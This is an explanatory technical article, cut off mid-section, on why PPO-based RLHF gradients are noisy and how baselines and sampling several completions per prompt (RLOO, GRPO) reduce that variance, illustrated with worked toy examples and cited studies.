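# Gradient noise in PPO-based RLHF and the effect of sampling more completions per prompt

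## What does PPO do in RLHF, and what does it mean for its gradient to be noisy?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to write text that people prefer. The model writes full answers, called completions, to a set of prompts. A second model trained on human judgements scores them, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the first model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. In the work that made RLHF well known, that algorithm was proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO uses a limited sample of completions to estimate the gradient, which gives the direction of each adjustment. A second sample of the same size from the same model would give a different estimate, and this variation between samples is the noise in the gradient.

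### The three stages of training

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard RLHF pipeline, which OpenAI used to turn GPT-3 into the InstructGPT models. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, GPT-3 learned to imitate answers that contractors had written for about 13,000 prompts.

In the second stage, labellers ranked between four and nine completions of the same prompt, and a reward model learned to predict their choices. A reward model takes a prompt $x$ and a completion $y$ and returns one number, $r(x,y)$. For a preferred completion $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, its training loss is

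$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Only the difference between two scores enters this loss. Adding ten points to every score would change nothing, so the zero point of the reward is a matter of convention.

The third stage is the reinforcement learning itself, on about 31,000 prompts with no human labels. The model under training now goes by the name of policy, written $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$: a probability distribution over completions of a prompt, with parameters $\theta$. Its reward is the reward model's score minus a penalty for drifting away from the supervised model it started as:

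$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta\,d(x,y), \qquad d(x,y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x).$$

The average of $d$ over completions is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), the earlier OpenAI project whose method Ouyang and colleagues followed, gives two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps completions close to the text the reward model was trained on. The coefficient $\beta$ was 0.05 in that project and 0.02 in InstructGPT. The objective $J(\theta)$ is the average of $R$ over prompts from the dataset and completions from the policy.

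### The gradient and its estimate

Nobody can compute $J(\theta)$ exactly, because the average runs over every possible string of tokens. Its gradient, however, has a form that sampling can estimate. Fix a prompt and treat $R$ for the moment as a fixed function of the completion. Then

$$\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,R(x,y) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

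The first equality uses the log-derivative identity $\nabla \pi = \pi\,\nabla \log \pi$, which follows from the chain rule. This turns a sum over all completions into an average over completions sampled from the policy, which we can estimate from a finite sample. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the same derivation in full.

The vector $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the score vector of the completion. (The name comes from statistics and has nothing to do with the reward model's score.) It has one entry per parameter and points in the direction that raises the log-probability of $y$ fastest. Its average under the policy is zero:

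$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] = \sum_y \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

Probabilities sum to one, so no change of parameters can make every completion more likely at once. For the same reason, the average score vector is zero. $R$ depends on $\theta$ through the KL penalty, but differentiating that part only adds $-\beta$ times the average score vector, so it contributes zero to the gradient.

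In training, the average over $N$ sampled pairs stands in for the expectation:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R(x_i,y_i)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i\mid x_i).$$

This estimate is right on average and wrong in any particular batch. One cheap way to make it less wrong is to subtract a baseline, a number $b(x)$ that does not depend on the completion in question:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[R\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\big] - b(x)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\big]$$
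$$= \mathbb{E}\big[R\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\big].$$

The average gradient stays where it was, whatever the baseline. Reward minus baseline is the advantage: how much better the completion did than expected.

A toy example shows how much a baseline can reduce this noise. Suppose a policy has a single parameter and chooses between two completions, A and B, each with probability one half. The score vector then has one entry, which we take to be $+\tfrac12$ for A and $-\tfrac12$ for B. If A earns a reward of 11 and B earns 10, the true gradient is $\tfrac12(5.5) + \tfrac12(-5) = 0.25$. Without a baseline, a single sample gives either 5.5 or −5, which is at least twenty times too large in magnitude and has the wrong sign half the time. Subtracting a baseline of 10.5 from the reward gives $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$ for A and $(-0.5)\times(-0.5) = 0.25$ for B, so every sample equals the true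 gradient. Almost all of the noise came from the ten points of reward that both completions shared, which don't affect the true gradient. A real language model has many parameters, and the score vectors of different completions point in different directions, so even the best baseline leaves some noise.

### One PPO update

PPO wraps this estimate in a cycle of four steps. The numbers below are mostly InstructGPT's.

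1. **Sample.** The current policy writes completions for a batch of prompts, 512 completions in all. A frozen record of this policy's probabilities, $\pi_{\text{old}}$, stays on hand for the fourth step.
2. **Score.** The reward model reads each finished completion and returns its number, which PPO credits to the last token. The KL penalty applies at every token along the way.
3. **Estimate advantages.** A second network, the critic (or value network), predicts at each token how much reward is still to come. Its prediction serves as the baseline. Because it depends only on the prompt and the tokens already written, the proof above carries over token by token.
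4. **Take clipped steps.** The optimiser changes the policy to make tokens with positive advantage likelier and tokens with negative advantage less likely, within a limit on how far each probability can usefully move.

The third step needs a little more detail. Let $r_t$ be the reward at token $t$ and $V_t$ the critic's prediction just before it. The critic's one-step error is $\delta_t = r_t + V_{t+1} - V_t$, and PPO usually adds these errors up with shrinking weights:

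$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the sum equals the reward received from token $t$ onwards minus the critic's prediction. A smaller $\lambda$ gives the critic's predictions more weight, which lowers the variance but introduces the critic's errors into the gradient. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* used $\lambda = 0.95$. Many implementations then rescale the advantages to a common spread. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a simulation framework for RLHF research, did this over the whole batch because rescaling within small minibatches had made training unstable.

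In the fourth step, let $\rho_t$ be the probability of a token under the policy as it now stands, divided by its probability under $\pi_{\text{old}}$. PPO maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_t\big),$$

with $\varepsilon = 0.2$. Once a token with positive advantage has become more than 20 per cent likelier than it was at sampling time, its contribution to the gradient drops to zero. The same happens to a token with negative advantage whose probability has fallen by more than 20 per cent. The critic trains alongside, by regression on the rewards that actually came in. Then the cycle starts again with fresh completions.

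At the first gradient step on a new batch, every $\rho_t$ equals one and nothing is clipped, so PPO's gradient is the ordinary policy gradient with $\hat A_t$ in place of the reward, and it has the same noise as that formula. Clipping limits how far one unlucky batch can move the policy, but it doesn't make the gradient's direction more accurate. Making more passes over the same batch doesn't either. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* made four passes over each batch where Ouyang and colleagues made one, but four passes over 512 completions still provide only 512 completions' worth of evidence. Ouyang and colleagues also split each batch into eight minibatches, so each gradient step used only 64 completions.

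Related methods differ from PPO mainly in how they compute the baseline. REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, multiplies the advantage by the score vector. It has no critic and uses at most a simple baseline, such as a running average of rewards. RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) samples several completions of each prompt and uses the mean reward of the others as the baseline for each one. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) keeps PPO's clipped steps but drops the critic. It subtracts the mean reward of the prompt's group of completions from each reward and usually divides by the group's standard deviation. As Lambert points out, methods without a critic give every token of a completion the same advantage, whereas PPO gives each token its own.

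### Bias, variance and the signal-to-noise ratio

An estimate $\hat g$ of the true gradient $g$ can have both bias and variance. Its bias is $\mathbb{E}[\hat g] - g$, the error that would remain after averaging over infinitely many batches. Its variance is $\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat g - \mathbb{E}[\hat g]\rVert^2$, the average squared distance between one batch's estimate and the mean estimate, summed over all parameters. The expected squared error is the squared length of the bias plus the variance. Drawing more completions reduces the variance but not the bias caused by a faulty critic or reward model.

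Variance alone says little, since an error of a given size matters less when the gradient is long. The signal-to-noise ratio puts the two on one scale:

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\lVert \mathbb{E}[\hat g]\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat g - \mathbb{E}[\hat g]\rVert^2}.$$

At a ratio of one, the typical error is as large as the gradient. In the toy case, the squared gradient is 0.0625 and the variance without a baseline is $5.25^2 \approx 27.6$, so the ratio is 1/441. Averaging $N$ independent samples divides the variance by $N$, so raising the ratio to one would take 441 completions. A baseline of 10, half a point away from the best value, gives a ratio of one with a single completion.

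The numerator contains the average estimate, including any bias. A high ratio therefore means that estimates from different batches point in a similar direction, even if that direction is wrong.

### How many completions, and of how many prompts

Dividing by $N$ assumes independent samples, but two completions of the same prompt share that prompt, so describing a batch takes two numbers. Let $B$ be the number of different prompts and $K$ the number of completions per prompt (also called samples per prompt, or group size). The batch then holds $N = B \times K$ completions. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) writes its PPO batches this way, as 1024 × 8, 2048 × 4 and 8192 × 1, which all come to 8,192 completions. "Sampling more completions" can mean raising $K$, raising $B$, or both. Starting from 512 prompts with one completion each, a fourfold increase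 could mean four completions for each of the same 512 prompts or one for each of 2,048 prompts. The term "batch size" is ambiguous between these, and its meaning can change within a single paper. Ouyang and colleagues use it for the number of prompts when they train the reward model and for the number of prompt–completion pairs when they run PPO.

Early PPO pipelines seem to have used $K = 1$, though the evidence is indirect. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes training on two million pairs of one prompt and one completion, in batches of 512 or 1,024. Ouyang and colleagues describe episodes in which the model receives a random prompt, produces one completion and gets a reward, which ends the episode. They ran 256,000 such episodes over about 31,000 prompts, so each prompt came up roughly eight times across 500 batches. If the draws were independent, a batch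 of 512 would have contained about four pairs of completions that shared a prompt by chance.

The best evidence of how the summarisation project sampled its prompts comes from *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024), which reproduced the project from scratch. The reproduction shuffled the prompts and drew them without replacement until the set ran out, so within a pass a batch of 512 held 512 different prompts. The paper presents the reuse of prompts as an educated guess, and one detail looks wrong. It assumes a set of 116,722 posts, which gives about 8.6 passes in a million episodes, but the original appendix describes a larger set for reinforcement learning, 287,790 posts with about 5 per cent held out, which gives between three and four. On either count, a prompt comes back in a later batch, after the policy has changed, which is not the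 same as drawing several completions of it at once. *REBEL* (2024) also suggests that PPO is run with one completion per prompt, since its settings for a summarisation experiment list a $K$ of 2 or 4 for RLOO and no $K$ for PPO, with the same batch size of 512.

Recent papers commonly sample eight completions per prompt. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) uses 128 prompts with eight completions each, for 1,024 completions per step. *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (2026) also uses eight for models from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, as does *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) for multi-step clinical cases. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) defaults to eight but uses four when generating completions takes too much compute. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation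 with Large Language Models* (2025) tested 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128.

All five of these papers use GRPO, which needs more than one completion per prompt. With only one, the group mean is that completion's own reward, so the advantage is always zero. PPO works at $K = 1$ because the critic supplies the baseline, so these papers are poor evidence about how people now run PPO. They do show that an early PPO recipe and a current GRPO recipe differ in both the algorithm and the number of completions per prompt, which confounds comparisons between them.

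## Why is the gradient so noisy when the model is a language model?

In the toy example above, the right baseline removed all of the noise because the policy made a single choice between two completions. A language model chooses hundreds of tokens in a row and usually receives one reward for all of them, which causes much of its gradient noise. Differences between prompts add more noise, and the signal is weak when completions receive nearly the same reward.

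### One score for a whole completion

Suppose a prompt has one right answer, with reward 1, and one wrong answer, with reward 0. The policy has a single parameter $\theta$ and answers correctly with probability $p = \sigma(\theta) = 0.2$. The score vector is $1-p = 0.8$ for the right answer and $-p = -0.2$ for the wrong one, so the true gradient is $0.2 \times 1 \times 0.8 = 0.16$. A single sampled completion instead gives one of the following estimates.

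| Rewards | Baseline | Estimate if right | Estimate if wrong | Variance | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 0 | none | 0.8 | 0 | 0.1024 | 0.25 |
| 1 or 0 | 0.2 (the mean reward) | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.0576 | 0.44 |
| 11 or 10 | none | 8.8 | −2 | 18.66 | 0.0014 |

Adding 10 to every reward leaves the true gradient at 0.16 but raises the number of completions needed for a signal-to-noise ratio of one from 4 to 729. Because the zero point of a reward model is arbitrary, only a baseline protects RLHF from the extra noise shown in the last row.

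Now suppose the policy writes 100 further tokens around its answer. Each is a choice between two wordings, with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8, and none of them affects the reward. The gradient estimate still multiplies every token's score vector by the advantage of the whole completion. *AlphaGo Podcast Errata* (Jang, 2026) describes this as broadcasting one advantage to every token. The irrelevant tokens' contributions cancel out over many samples, because their score vectors average zero whatever the answer is, but they don't cancel out in a single sample. If the answer happens to be right, the update also makes all 100 wordings in that sample more likely. Each of these tokens adds the variance of the reward times the mean square of its score vector, $0.16 \times 0.16 = 0.0256$, to the variance of the estimate. Together they raise it from 0.0576 to 2.62, and the signal-to-noise ratio drops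 from 0.44 to about 0.01.

PPO's critic can in principle prevent this. A perfect critic's prediction would change only at the answer token, so with $\lambda = 0$ only that token would have a nonzero advantage. Real critics make errors, and a larger $\lambda$ brings back some of the noise. At $\lambda = 0.95$, a token 20 places before the answer still receives 36 per cent of the answer token's advantage.

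### Longer completions

When the only reward comes at the end of a completion, treating each token as a separate action gives the same gradient estimator as treating the whole completion as one action. With rewards along the way, treating tokens separately lowers the variance, because a token's score vector is no longer multiplied by rewards that came before it. Jang had suggested on a podcast that variance grows with the square of a completion's length, and that treating tokens separately therefore makes training noisier. He withdrew the comparison in an erratum.

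He kept the quadratic growth as a worst case. Write $s_t$ for the score vector of token $t$ in a completion of $T$ tokens. Then

$$\text{Var}\Big(R\sum_{t=1}^{T} s_t\Big) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{Var}(R\,s_t) + 2\sum_{i<j}\text{Cov}(R\,s_i,\,R\,s_j).$$

A completion of $T$ tokens has $T$ variance terms and $T(T-1)/2$ covariance terms. For 500 tokens, that is 500 variance terms and 124,750 covariance terms. If most of the covariances were positive and of similar size, the variance would grow with $T^2$.

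To see whether they are, we can first hold the reward constant. Given the tokens before position $j$, the score vector $s_j$ averages zero, for the same reason that the score vector of a whole completion does. Those tokens also determine any earlier $s_i$, so the average of $s_i \cdot s_j$ is zero too. Every covariance term is therefore zero, and the variance grows linearly with $T$. Nonzero covariances can therefore come only from the reward, which depends on all the tokens.

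Even then they can't produce quadratic growth if the reward has a fixed range. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, prove this in two steps. If $|R| \le M$, then replacing $R^2$ by $M^2$ can only increase the average of $R^2\,\lVert\sum s_t\rVert^2$. What remains is the constant-reward case, where the cross terms vanish. If in addition the mean square of each token's score vector is at most $C$, then

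$$\text{Var}\Big(R\sum_{t=1}^{T} s_t\Big) \le M^2\,C\,T.$$

Growth is quadratic or faster only if the range of the reward grows with length. If the total reward is a sum of per-token rewards, each with a fixed maximum, the bound becomes cubic.

A coin-tossing policy shows how the covariances can all be positive while the variance stays within the linear bound. Each token is heads or tails with probability one half, all tokens share one parameter, and each score vector is $+\tfrac12$ or $-\tfrac12$. Only an all-heads completion earns a reward of 1. All the score vectors in a rewarded completion point the same way, so every covariance is positive, and the variance is $\tfrac{T^2}{4}\,2^{-T}(1-2^{-T})$. The variance does contain a factor of $T^2$, but the probability of earning the reward, $2^{-T}$, shrinks much faster than $T^2$ grows.

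Linear growth is still a serious problem for long completions. Wei and colleagues measured the gradient's noise scale, which is the variance per sample divided by the squared length of the mean gradient, on two standard control tasks, Pendulum (swinging up a pole) and HalfCheetah (making a simulated animal run). Going from 5 actions to 200 raised the noise scale of GRPO's gradient from 13 to 533 in Pendulum and from 144 to 4,032 in HalfCheetah. These are 41-fold and 28-fold increases for a 40-fold increase in length, so the growth was roughly linear. They used small networks and did not repeat the measurement on language models. Their proof also leaves out GRPO's group baseline and PPO's critic-based advantages, so it suggests how noise scales in those methods but does not guarantee it.

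### Prompts of different difficulty

A batch contains some prompts that the policy nearly always answers well and others that it almost never does, so the typical reward varies between prompts. With a learned reward model, the typical reward can differ even between prompts whose completions are equally good. Its training loss only compares completions of the same prompt, so the model can score one prompt's completions around 0 and another's around 10 without increasing the loss.

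A baseline shared by the whole batch can't correct for differences in reward level between prompts. Suppose that half the prompts have rewards of 0 and 1, half have rewards of 10 and 11, and the policy gets the higher reward with probability 0.2 on all of them. The mean reward is 5.2. Using that as the baseline gives a one-completion estimate an average variance of 4.06, about 70 times the variance with each prompt's own mean as the baseline. The critic in PPO can learn each prompt's reward level, and the group mean in RLOO and GRPO adjusts to it automatically.

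Hard prompts are noisier even with their own baseline. In the two-answer example, the true gradient is $p(1-p)$, and with the mean reward as baseline the signal-to-noise ratio of one completion is

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{(1-2p)^2}.$$

At $p = 0.2$ this is the 0.44 in the table. At $p = 0.01$ it is about 0.01, so reaching a ratio of one takes nearly 100 completions of that prompt. With eight completions, all of them fail 92 per cent of the time.

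The policy gradient also differs from prompt to prompt. The gradient that improves answers about chemistry may have little in common with the one that improves summaries, so a batch's average gradient depends on which prompts are in it, no matter how many completions each prompt gets.

### When all completions score alike

For a single prompt, subtracting the mean reward $\bar r$ leaves the expected gradient unchanged, so it equals the average of $(r - \bar r)\,s$, where $s$ is the score vector of the whole completion. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then limits its length:

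$$\lVert g \rVert \le \sqrt{\text{Var}(r)}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\lVert s\rVert^2}.$$

The first factor is the standard deviation of the reward across completions of the prompt, which is the square root of the reward spread. In the two-answer example, both factors are 0.4, and their product equals the true gradient of 0.16. If every completion the policy is likely to write earns about the same reward, the gradient is close to zero, whether that reward is high or low.

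Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) proved a result of this kind for language models in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*. Their bound is proportional to the product of the standard deviation to the power of two-thirds, the maximum completion length, and a measure of how strongly the model's outputs respond to its parameters. It also holds for PPO with an extra term that is zero at the start of each iteration and grows as the policy moves away from $\pi_{\text{old}}$.

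They then looked for such prompts in GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets, using GPT-2 and T5 models. Three of the datasets contained many prompts whose rewards had a low average and almost no spread, and reinforcement learning did little to improve them. The Adam optimiser did not solve the problem because it rescales the gradient of the whole batch, so a prompt with a negligible gradient still contributes almost nothing compared with the others. A higher learning rate didn't solve it either. Initial supervised fine-tuning did help, and on some datasets very little was enough: after fine-tuning on 1 per cent of the inputs, reinforcement learning reached 96 per cent of the reward it reached after fine-tuning on all of them.

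The reward model, as well as the policy, can cause a low spread. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, point out that researchers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of pairs of completions that it ranks correctly. Accuracy does not measure how far apart the scores are. A model that scores three completions 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502 may rank them perfectly and still give the policy almost no gradient. The paper proves that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the average reward spread to the power of −1/3. Cutting the spread by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum ten times longer, whatever the accuracy. The proof shows that a gradient that starts small also stays small, because the higher derivatives shrink along with it. A second theorem, for a simplified policy with a separate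 parameter for each completion, shows that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with an almost completely inaccurate one.

The accompanying experiment trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with RLOO on six reward models and used a strong public reward model as a stand-in for the ground truth. Five of the six came from different mixtures of preference data. The researchers made the sixth by squeezing the ground-truth scores together without changing their order. It ranked every pair correctly, but its reward spread was 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the other five. The policy trained on it improved more slowly in ground-truth reward than policies trained on less accurate models, which ranked 59 to 66 per cent of pairs of the policy's own completions correctly. After one epoch, the gain in ground-truth reward had a correlation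 of 0.83 with reward spread and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own completions. These correlations may not be typical, because they come from only six reward models, one of which was built to be accurate but produce slow improvement.

Accuracy also mattered in these experiments. One public reward model had the largest spread of rewards for every policy tested and produced the largest gains in its own score, but it was inaccurate, and the ground-truth reward did not rise to match. In long enough training runs, the ground-truth reward also levelled off sooner under imperfect reward models, and sometimes fell.

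These theorems assume exact gradients, so they describe a weak signal but leave out sampling noise. A weak signal doesn't necessarily mean a low signal-to-noise ratio. If the rewards and the baseline in the two-answer example all shrink tenfold, the signal and the noise shrink equally and the ratio stays at 0.44. The ratio falls when some of the noise doesn't shrink with the signal. For example, if the baseline is half a point too low, the ratio is 0.13 when the two answers are one point apart, but 0.005 when they are a tenth of a point apart.

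Multiplying all the rewards by a constant does not help, because it increases the noise as much as the signal. Razin and colleagues warn of this in their 2025 paper, and in preliminary experiments rescaling did not change the results. They suggest that more careful rescaling might work alongside better gradient estimates, for instance from more completions per prompt.

*Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (Yang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) widens the spread more selectively. For each group of completions, its method finds the rewards with the largest spread that keep the original order, allowed range and average, weighting each completion by its probability under the initial policy. Some completions get the maximum allowed reward, some get the minimum, and any others share one value in between. For example, four equally likely completions scored 0.60, 0.50, 0.48 and 0.42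 on a scale from 0 to 1 would receive 1, 1, 0 and 0. In experiments on Pythia with eight completions per prompt, GRPO with these adjusted rewards reached a higher ground-truth reward than ordinary GRPO after the same number of steps, with both of the reward models tested.

GRPO already divides by the group's standard deviation, so stretching the rewards uniformly would have had no effect. The gain must come from how the method redistributes rewards within a group. But the completions scored 0.50 and 0.48 were nearly tied and end up at opposite extremes, so a small error by the reward model could turn one of the best completions into one of the worst. Yang and colleagues measured rewards but not gradient noise, so it is unclear whether their updates were more accurate or only larger.

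### Measurements of gradient noise

Ilyas and colleagues studied PPO's gradients on simulated robots in *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (2018). They computed the gradient several times from fresh samples of the same policy and compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They also compared each estimate with a reference gradient computed from about a million samples instead of the usual 2,000. According to the summary in *Towards Combining On-Off-Policy Methods for Real-World Applications* (2019), the estimates agreed poorly with the reference and with each other, and the agreement got worse as training went on or the task became harder. Using the critic as a baseline helped only marginally, but PPO still trained working policies.

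The most informative figures for language models come from Li, Wang and colleagues' *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026). They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths problems with GRPO, using eight completions per prompt and 64 to 4,096 prompts per batch, and recorded the length of the gradient. The squared length of a gradient estimate is, on average, the squared length of the expected gradient plus the variance, which is inversely proportional to batch size. When noise dominates, quadrupling the batch therefore halves the length, giving a slope of −0.5 on a log-log plot. The measured slope was −0.468 between 64 and 1,024 prompts. The decline clearly flattened only at the largest sizes, where going from 2,048 to 4,096 prompts multiplied the length by 0.82, compared with 0.71 for pure noise.

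Those last two batch sizes allow a rough estimate of the noise. If the gradient's squared length is a constant (the signal) plus a term that halves when the batch doubles (the noise), then the two are about equal at 4,096 prompts, or some 33,000 completions. The same calculation predicts a slope of −0.46 for the smaller batches, close to the measured one. At 64 prompts with eight completions each, which matches the 512 completions in an InstructGPT batch, it implies a signal-to-noise ratio below 0.02. By the formula that Wei and colleagues use for unbiased estimates, $1/\sqrt{1 + 1/\text{SNR}}$, the expected cosine similarity with the true gradient would be about 0.13. However, gradient length is only an indirect measure of noise, and Li and colleagues changed the learning rate along with the batch size, so the runs passed through different policies. The estimate is therefore only good to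 an order of magnitude, and it covers one model on one kind of task.

*GradAlign* (2026), which proposes choosing training problems by comparing their gradients with those of a validation set, tests this more directly. It computes each problem's similarity score twice, from separate samples of completions, and measures the correlation between the two sets of scores. For a 1.5-billion-parameter maths model, the correlation was 0.30 with 32 completions per problem, 0.49 with 128 and 0.79 with 512. Recent papers commonly use a group size of eight completions per problem, a quarter of the smallest sample here.

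### Why so little information is enough

It may seem surprising that training works with gradients this noisy and a reward that can supply so little information. In pretraining, the model gets a target for every token. A pass-or-fail reward supplies at most one bit per completion, and only 0.72 bits if the policy passes 20 per cent of the time. If InstructGPT's 256,000 episodes had returned only pass or fail, they would have supplied at most 32 kilobytes.

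One explanation is that this count treats all bits as equally useful. Most of what a model learns from predicting every token has little to do with whether an answer succeeds, whereas the reward measures only success. A pretrained model also has most of the necessary skills already, so training only has to make it use them more reliably, which may take few bits. This would explain why reinforcement learning needs a capable model to start from, because at a pass rate of 1 per cent a completion supplies only 0.08 bits.

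The explanation is a conjecture about the reward, not the gradient. A reward can measure success perfectly and still produce a very noisy update, as in the example with 100 irrelevant tokens. The noise changes direction with each batch, while the true gradient changes slowly if the steps are small, so over hundreds of updates the noise partly cancels and the signal adds up.

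## How do more completions of the same prompt reduce the variance?

Some of this noise can also cancel within a single update if the batch holds several completions of each prompt. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) describes two benefits of the extra completions. The update can average $K$ gradient estimates instead of relying on one. Each completion also gets a baseline from the rewards of the prompt's other completions, which indicate how much reward that prompt usually earns.

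Averaging over $K$ completions of a prompt is enough on its own to divide the within-prompt variance by $K$, whether the baseline is chosen in advance or there is none. Completions of other prompts also average out noise and reduce the variation between prompts as well, but they give no information about the typical reward for this prompt.

Averaging and the baseline can reduce the variance by very different amounts, as the two-answer example from the previous section shows. The policy answers correctly with probability 0.2, and the true gradient is 0.16. With rewards of 11 for a correct answer and 10 for an incorrect one, a single completion without a baseline gives a variance of 18.66. Averaging four completions lowers it to 4.67. Also using those four completions to estimate a baseline lowers it to 0.0187, a further reduction by a factor of 250. With rewards of 1 and 0, averaging alone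 gives 0.0256, and the baseline lowers that by only about a quarter.

### The leave-one-out baseline

Let $r_1,\dots,r_K$ be the rewards of $K$ completions of one prompt, with the KL penalty included, and let $s_1,\dots,s_K$ be their score vectors. The mean of all $K$ rewards contains the completion's own reward, so RLOO uses the mean of the others:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}(r_i - b_i)\,s_i, \qquad b_i = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\ne i} r_j.$$

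The proof that this is unbiased takes one line. The baseline $b_i$ depends only on the other completions, which the policy samples independently of completion $i$, so

$$\mathbb{E}[b_i\,s_i] = \mathbb{E}[b_i]\;\mathbb{E}[s_i] = 0.$$

Each term of the sum therefore averages to the prompt's true gradient, and so does the whole estimate.

Since $b_i = (K\bar r - r_i)/(K-1)$, where $\bar r$ is the mean of all $K$ rewards, we can also write RLOO as

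$$\hat g = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{i=1}^{K}(r_i-\bar r)\,s_i.$$

Titsias and Shi (2021), in *Double Control Variates for Gradient Estimation in Discrete Latent Variable Models*, point out that this is the usual unbiased estimate of the covariance between the reward and the score vector. The $K-1$ appears for the same reason as in a sample variance.

A third form is the most intuitive. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, show that the estimate equals the average of

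$$\tfrac12\,(r_i-r_j)(s_i-s_j)$$

over all pairs of completions. Each pair moves the policy towards the better completion and away from the worse one, in proportion to the difference between their rewards. Anything that raises both rewards equally drops out, including the arbitrary zero point of a reward model.

RLOO is usually traced to *Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!* (Kool, van Hoof and Welling, 2019), a workshop paper about training a neural network to output short tours through a set of points (the travelling salesman problem). The usual approach sampled one tour per problem and took its baseline from elsewhere, such as the batch average or an extra tour built greedily. Kool and colleagues sampled several tours per problem and used those same tours to compute the baseline, and the network needed significantly less data. Their poster adds that the network has to encode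 each problem only once, however many tours it produces.

The idea is a little older. In a later paper, *Estimating Gradients for Discrete Random Variables by Sampling without Replacement* (2020), Kool, van Hoof and Welling say that they adopted it from VIMCO, an estimator that Mnih and Rezende published in 2016. Titsias and Shi also credit Salimans and Knowles (2014). The 2020 paper proposes a refinement that never samples the same output twice. With four samples, on an autoencoder with $10^{20}$ possible codes, the refinement had a log-variance of 7.05, compared with 7.06 for RLOO. Long completions rarely repeat, so the refinement would probably add as little in RLHF.

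### K completions do the work of K − 1

A simplifying assumption leads to a simple formula for RLOO's variance. Suppose that a completion's reward is independent of its score vector, and write $v = \mathbb{E}\lVert s\rVert^2$ for the mean squared length of the score vector. The variance of the estimate is then

$$\frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{i,j}\mathbb{E}\big[(r_i-b_i)(r_j-b_j)\big]\;\mathbb{E}[s_i\cdot s_j].$$

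When $i$ and $j$ differ, $s_i$ and $s_j$ are independent and each averages zero, so those terms vanish. The remaining $K$ terms each contain $\mathbb{E}[(r_i-b_i)^2]$. The reward $r_i$ contributes $\text{Var}(r)$ to this, and the baseline, a mean of $K-1$ other rewards, contributes $\text{Var}(r)/(K-1)$. Together they make $\text{Var}(r)\,K/(K-1)$, which gives

$$\text{Var}(\hat g_{\text{RLOO}}) = \frac{1}{K^2}\cdot K\cdot \text{Var}(r)\,\frac{K}{K-1}\cdot v = \frac{\text{Var}(r)\,v}{K-1}.$$

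If the baseline were the prompt's true mean reward, the same calculation would give a variance of $\text{Var}(r)\,v/K$. RLOO with $K$ completions therefore has the same variance as a perfect baseline with $K-1$ completions. Having to estimate the baseline is equivalent to losing one completion, which is half of the batch at $K=2$ but only an eighth at $K=8$.

The assumption that rewards are independent of score vectors can't hold exactly in a useful training run, because their covariance is the true gradient and independence would make it zero. The formula describes the noise well only when most of the score vector is unrelated to the reward.

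### The two-answer example with several completions

Take rewards of 1 and 0 again, and suppose a group of four completions contains one right answer and three wrong ones. The right answer's baseline is the mean of three zeros, so its advantage is 1. Each wrong answer's baseline is the mean of 1, 0 and 0, so its advantage is $-\tfrac13$. The score vectors are 0.8 for right and −0.2 for wrong, and the estimate is

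$$\tfrac14\Big(1\times 0.8 + 3\times\big(-\tfrac13\big)\times(-0.2)\Big) = \tfrac14\,(0.8+0.2) = 0.25.$$

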